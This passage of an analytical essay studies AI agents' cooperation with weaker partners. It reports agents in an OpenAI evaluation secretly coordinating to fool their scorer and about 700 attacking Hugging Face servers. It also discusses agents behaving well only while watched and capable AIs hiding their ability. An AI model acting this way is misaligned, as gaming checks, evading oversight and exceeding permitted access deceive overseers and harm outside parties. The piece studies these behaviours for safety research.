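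| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, but that compares a Mini model with a newer, smaller Nano one. Cooperation still fell sharply within both the Mini and Nano lines, though not in all of OpenAI's newer models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Anthropic's larger models cooperated around 70% of the time and its small Haiku models around 40%.

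Someone extrapolating from OpenAI's small models would therefore expect future models to defect almost always, while someone extrapolating from Google's would expect increasing cooperation. Greater capability doesn't explain both trends. The newer models in Perrault and Wilder's experiments also differed sharply from one another.

A rising average can also hide which kind of cooperation is increasing. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time overall but stopped completely in the announced last round. Google's newer models became more cooperative with partners that could still respond, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat partners that couldn't. Developers would need to measure the threat effect again for each new model.

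### Being told that a partner is weak

Neither SovSim nor *Project Deal* shows what an agent does when it has real control over something its partner needs. A prompt can make a partner powerless within a game without giving the agent any real power. In SovSim, the king could take the whole pool, but the pool was imaginary. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic's stronger model bargained better than the weaker one over real goods, but the worst that could happen to people represented by the weaker model was losing a sale.

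The people running the test can read the agent's transcript, retrain it or decline to release it. An agent may treat a powerless partner well to avoid being retrained or withheld, and this would look like unconditional cooperation. It might behave differently if it could escape the testers' control. Telling the agent that nobody is watching doesn't solve the problem, because it may reasonably disbelieve this.

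Strong agents may also be hard to identify. In another part of Mohseni's model, people stop the development of any AI they know to be highly capable. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, they all hide their ability, including those that care about people. A developer who tests only agents that look strong would then miss the highly capable ones.

An experiment can come closer to testing real power by varying what the agent is told separately from what it can do. In the earlier office task, an agent divides computer time and the other team can appeal. In one version, experimenters could tell the agent that appeals never succeed. In another, they could tell it nothing about this but give it a working permission to cancel appeals, which it would discover in the scheduling tool. If the agent divides the time equally in the first version but cancels appeals in the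 second, then telling it that the other team is weak is a poor substitute for giving it actual control. If it is fair in both, that is better evidence that it would treat weaker partners fairly, though still only in a task its developers can inspect and undo.

### Agents that gave up their own success

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (November 2026) described agents that gave up their chance of completing a task to help their group. The original account of these events, which took place in July, is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

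OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. The agents were meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks, and they began working together to find ways to fool the program that scored them. Some of their experiments could produce information useful to everyone but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinating agents sent recruiters to find volunteers, usually among agents with little of their computing budget left.

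METR describes several agents that faced this choice:

- One set up a script to tell the others how the scoring worked after its own run had ended. It reasoned that it would never see the result and that the act was altruistic.
- Another had a large budget left and worried about losing its chance. The others urged it on, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how the experiment went.
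- A third promised to take part, then tried to delay. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. It apparently decided to go ahead, but METR did not confirm that it did.
- The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts removed its own shortly before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Once an agent's run has ended, the group can't punish it or give it anything, so fear of retaliation by the other agents is a poor explanation for these sacrifices. Some of the sacrifices fit the definition of unconditional cooperation.

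The sacrifices are weaker evidence of how much the agents cared about one another, because many of the volunteers thought they had almost nothing to lose. They had obtained the answer to their task by an unintended route and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, though OpenAI ran no such check. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of success, and that its experiment has a 1% chance of letting 300 others succeed. By running the experiment, it gives up 0.05 expected successes of its own and adds 3 for the others. This is worthwhile if v, the value it places on another agent's success relative to its own, is above 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so an agent that valued another's success at a fiftieth of its own could still volunteer.

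The recipients were also copies or close relatives of the same model, working towards a shared goal. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured such partners in Perrault and Wilder's experiments. An agent might also have volunteered because it expected similar agents to reason the same way and volunteer too.

According to i24NEWS, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three other possible causes: training to be agreeable, which would make agents easy to persuade; the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing; and training that rewards a group of agents for a shared result. Persuasion can't be the whole explanation, since some agents near the end of their budgets tried the reporting scripts before the recruiting began. METR's account doesn't separate the other two causes. It has no comparison group and omits the number of agents that refused.

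None of these agents was helping a weaker partner, and their generosity did not extend to outsiders. In the same days, about 700 of them attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly in search of information about the scoring. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely changed what they did. When an AI system labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or repay them. (An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the labels closely.)

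A controlled version would give an agent a good chance of finishing its own task and let it give up that chance for someone else, with no messages urging it to. The experimenter would vary whether the beneficiary is a copy of the agent, a weaker model from another developer, or a person with no way to respond. If the agent makes the sacrifice only for its copy, we could learn little from its behaviour in July about how it would treat people who had lost their power over it.
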